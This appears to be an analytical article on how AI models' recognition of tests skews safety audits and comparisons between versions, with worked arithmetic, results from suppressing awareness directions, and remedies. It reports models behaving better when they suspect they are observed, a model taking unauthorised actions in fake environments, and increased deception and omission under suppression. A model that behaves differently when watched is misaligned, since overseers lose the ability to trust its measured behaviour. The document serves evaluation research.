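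Changing the answer format can reduce the problem. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, play 50 characters with known personalities. Each model answered once honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the two sets of answers differed significantly for all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the models instead had to choose the more accurate of two equally flattering statements, so that they couldn't claim every virtue, only 4 of the 45 differences were still significant.

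The paired format recovered the characters' true personalities less accurately, perhaps partly because it collected 30 answers instead of 60. The 41 non-significant shifts may not have been zero, and some models still shifted by a noticeable amount. The experiment didn't measure how much the models would shift without an instruction to impress. A tester who has to use questionnaires could still give both model versions the paired format and check whether the comparison agrees with the one from ordinary ratings.

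### How recognition changes a comparison

Audits of behaviour have a similar problem if a model acts differently in tests it recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognises and 10% of those it doesn't. Its successor behaves in exactly the same way in each condition, but recognises 60% of the tests instead of 20% (invented figures):

old version: 0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 10% = 8.4%

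new version: 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 10% = 5.2%

The developer would see misbehaviour fall by more than a third. If neither version mistakes real conversations for tests, both would misbehave with users 10% of the time.

Recognition can also make a model look worse. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 measures seriously harmful actions that a model takes after deciding its situation isn't real. Mythos 5 did this significantly more than Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5. If a model is more careless when it thinks nothing is at stake, a successor that recognises more tests will misbehave more often in testing.

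The same arithmetic limits how much recognition can explain. Recognition lowers the measured rate most if a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, in which case the rate falls in proportion to the share of unrecognised tests. According to the figures cheema quotes, the share of audit transcripts with clear awareness was 32% for Opus 5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Suppose recognition in the weakened-sandbox test also rose from 32% to 43% between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. The unrecognised share would fall from 68% to 57%, which could reduce the 21% rate for Mythos 5.1 to about 17.6%. The actual rate for Mythos 5.2 was 3.1%, and recognition would have to rise to about 90% to explain that. Most of the improvement therefore probably has another cause, unless Mythos 5.2 recognises far more tests than its transcripts show.

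#### Discarding the recognised tests

Excluding every conversation in which the model says it suspects a test could create a false improvement, because it would leave the two versions with different scenarios. This could happen even if models always said when they suspected a test.

Suppose the new version recognises all the tests the old one did and half of the rest. In this invented example, the old version misbehaves 14% of the time on the tests that only the new version recognises, and both versions misbehave 6% of the time on the tests that neither recognises. If the tester removes from each version's results the tests that version recognised, the old version scores 10%, the average of 14% and 6%, and the new version scores 6%. Misbehaviour seems to have fallen by 4 points, although the versions act alike on the tests neither recognises. Comparing them only on those tests correctly shows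 no change there, but leaves out most of the audit.

### How often models recognise tests

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether an early copy of Opus 4.8 could tell records of real use from synthetic copies of the same tasks. In its card for the model, Anthropic reports an accuracy of 79% for Opus 4.8, the same as for Mythos Preview, and 68% for Opus 4.7. Guessing would score about 50% if there were equal numbers of each.

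Anthropic's summary of the institute's results doesn't give the number of records. The 11-point difference would be statistically significant with 200 separate records per model, but not quite with 100. The synthetic copies were also a difficult case. Opus 4.8 could reliably tell the institute's ordinary tests from real use.

Being able to recognise a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. The institute also counted how often the models brought up the possibility themselves:

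| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when asked to tell real tasks from synthetic copies | 68% | 79% |
| Unprompted remarks, when the model starts the research task itself | 21.7% | 26.3% |
| Unprompted remarks, when it continues sabotage already under way | 3.4% | 1.2% |

Both tests with unprompted remarks examined whether the model would undermine AI safety research. Remarks became more common in one and rarer in the other, so neither figure is a good substitute for the accuracy in the first row. By contrast, the institute found that Sonnet 4.5 wasn't especially good at recognising tests when asked, but Anthropic saw its unprompted remarks and internal signs of awareness increase during training. Anthropic interpreted this to mean that the ability had been there from early on and had become more prominent in the model's thinking.

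Test awareness also doesn't rise with every release. In May 2026, Anthropic said that remarks about being tested had increased in recent models but were below their peak in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The rate for Mythos 5.1 in September was in line with earlier models. A developer that uses Sonnet 4.5 as a fixed baseline may therefore be comparing a new version with one that commented on tests more often, which could make the new version look worse than it is.

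A model can also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic examined Opus 4.8's internal activity during training and found that the model seemed to be thinking about a grader in about 5% of episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that translates internal activity into short descriptions. In one long test, a simulated user became dependent on the model over many months. The model handled this well and kept pointing the user towards friends and a therapist, but the tool's output described the conversation as a graded exercise.

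In other transcripts, Mythos 5.1 seemed to realise that it was in a fake environment with an opportunity to take an unauthorised action, and took it anyway. These cases support the idea that a model can behave well or badly when it recognises a test. They can't show how common each is, because Anthropic mostly examined transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, from an early copy of the model. Anthropic also said in its card for Opus 4.8 that it didn't yet trust this kind of tool to give precise rates.

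### Suppressing the signs of awareness

The most direct experiment is to weaken a model's awareness that it is being tested and see whether it behaves differently. Anthropic began doing this with Sonnet 4.5, after noticing that models rarely do anything harmful in a test when they say they are in one.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic recorded the model's internal activity on a sentence about an AI being tested and on a matching sentence about an AI talking with a user. The difference between the recordings gives a direction that researchers can suppress while the model runs. Anthropic made two more directions, one for being monitored and one for acting differently when observed, and tested each on 200 audit scenarios chosen partly because they tended to prompt remarks about testing.

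Suppressing any of the three made such remarks less common and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Anthropic reports particularly large increases in cooperating with misuse, deceiving without being prompted to, leaving out important information, and giving reasoning that didn't match the answer. Behaviours that had almost never occurred, such as seeking power, stayed rare. Suppression had increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's earlier models too, typically by making them comply with requests they would normally refuse.

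Anthropic also suppressed directions unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. This had the same effects, though usually weaker, and suppressing one of these directions reduced remarks about testing about as much as suppressing the test-related ones did. All the suppression made the model's output measurably worse, especially suppression of the monitoring direction. Some of the extra misbehaviour therefore came from the disturbance itself. For example, if misbehaviour rose from 1.5 to 2.1 with awareness suppressed and to 1.8 with an unrelated direction suppressed (invented figures), only about half of the 0.6-point rise could be attributed to suppressing awareness.

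Anthropic tentatively concludes that awareness may make Opus 4.8 slightly more honest, forthright and thorough, and is somewhat reassured by the modest size of the changes. In the scenarios with the largest increases, the model often identified a problem in its reasoning and then went ahead or failed to mention it.

A critic could still worry that if a model is more honest when it suspects a test, users may get less honesty than its score implies. In a post, cheema asks Anthropic to measure the size of this effect. The irrelevant directions weaken both the benign and the worrying interpretations, because a gap between the model's reasoning and its answer could come from damaged output.

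Neither interpretation shows whether awareness of being tested improves the new version's apparent behaviour more than the old version's. To find out, a developer would have to run the experiment on both versions, subtract the effect of suppressing irrelevant directions from each result, and compare what remains. Even then, the same strength of suppression might damage one model more than the other.

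An easier test is to run both versions through each scenario twice, adding a sentence in one run to tell the model that the conversation is a test. If the added sentence greatly reduces misbehaviour in one version, that version's score probably depends on whether it recognises the test. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the version may behave the same either way or may have recognised the test without being told.

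### What each remedy preserves

Keeping the scenarios private preserves most of the comparison, because the developer can reuse them for several releases. But an outside tester has to send them to the developer's servers for every test, and depends on the developer to keep them out of training. Replacing some of the scenarios after each release limits the damage from a leak, as long as the old version is also tested on the new ones. Privacy does little to stop a model from recognising a test, however, since the model can identify it by its style.

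One way to reduce recognition is to make the test sessions more realistic. Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to judge how likely each of a set of audit transcripts and 89 real sessions from Anthropic staff was to be synthetic. The model easily picked out the fully simulated transcripts but had more trouble with those that continued real sessions in a working sandbox. Internal signs of test awareness were also weaker in simulated sessions modelled on real ones than in other audit transcripts. In about 30% of the sessions modelled on real ones, these signs were no stronger than in the median real session, compared with the 50% we'd expect if there were no difference.

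A developer who makes a test more realistic has to rerun it on the old version, because the test has changed. The new version may also recognise a session as a test when the old version does not. Developers should therefore measure how often each version recognises the test and publish those rates beside the trait scores.

Replaying real conversations gives both versions an identical and mostly genuine history, so the tester can compare their next replies in pairs. The earlier replies came from whichever model the user had at the time, which may make the conversation seem more natural to closely related models. Anthropic warns that the large amount of genuine text may have outweighed the few synthetic turns in Opus 4.8's ratings, so a low rating doesn't prove that those turns were convincing. The developer also has to keep the replayed conversations out of training, or the newer version may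 already have seen them.

Replays can only start from situations that have already occurred. Anthropic still relies on simulated sessions for many high-stakes situations, because it has no real data that resembles them. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of recognisable tests altogether, but it gives the weakest comparison between versions, since each version gets different users, tasks and safeguards.
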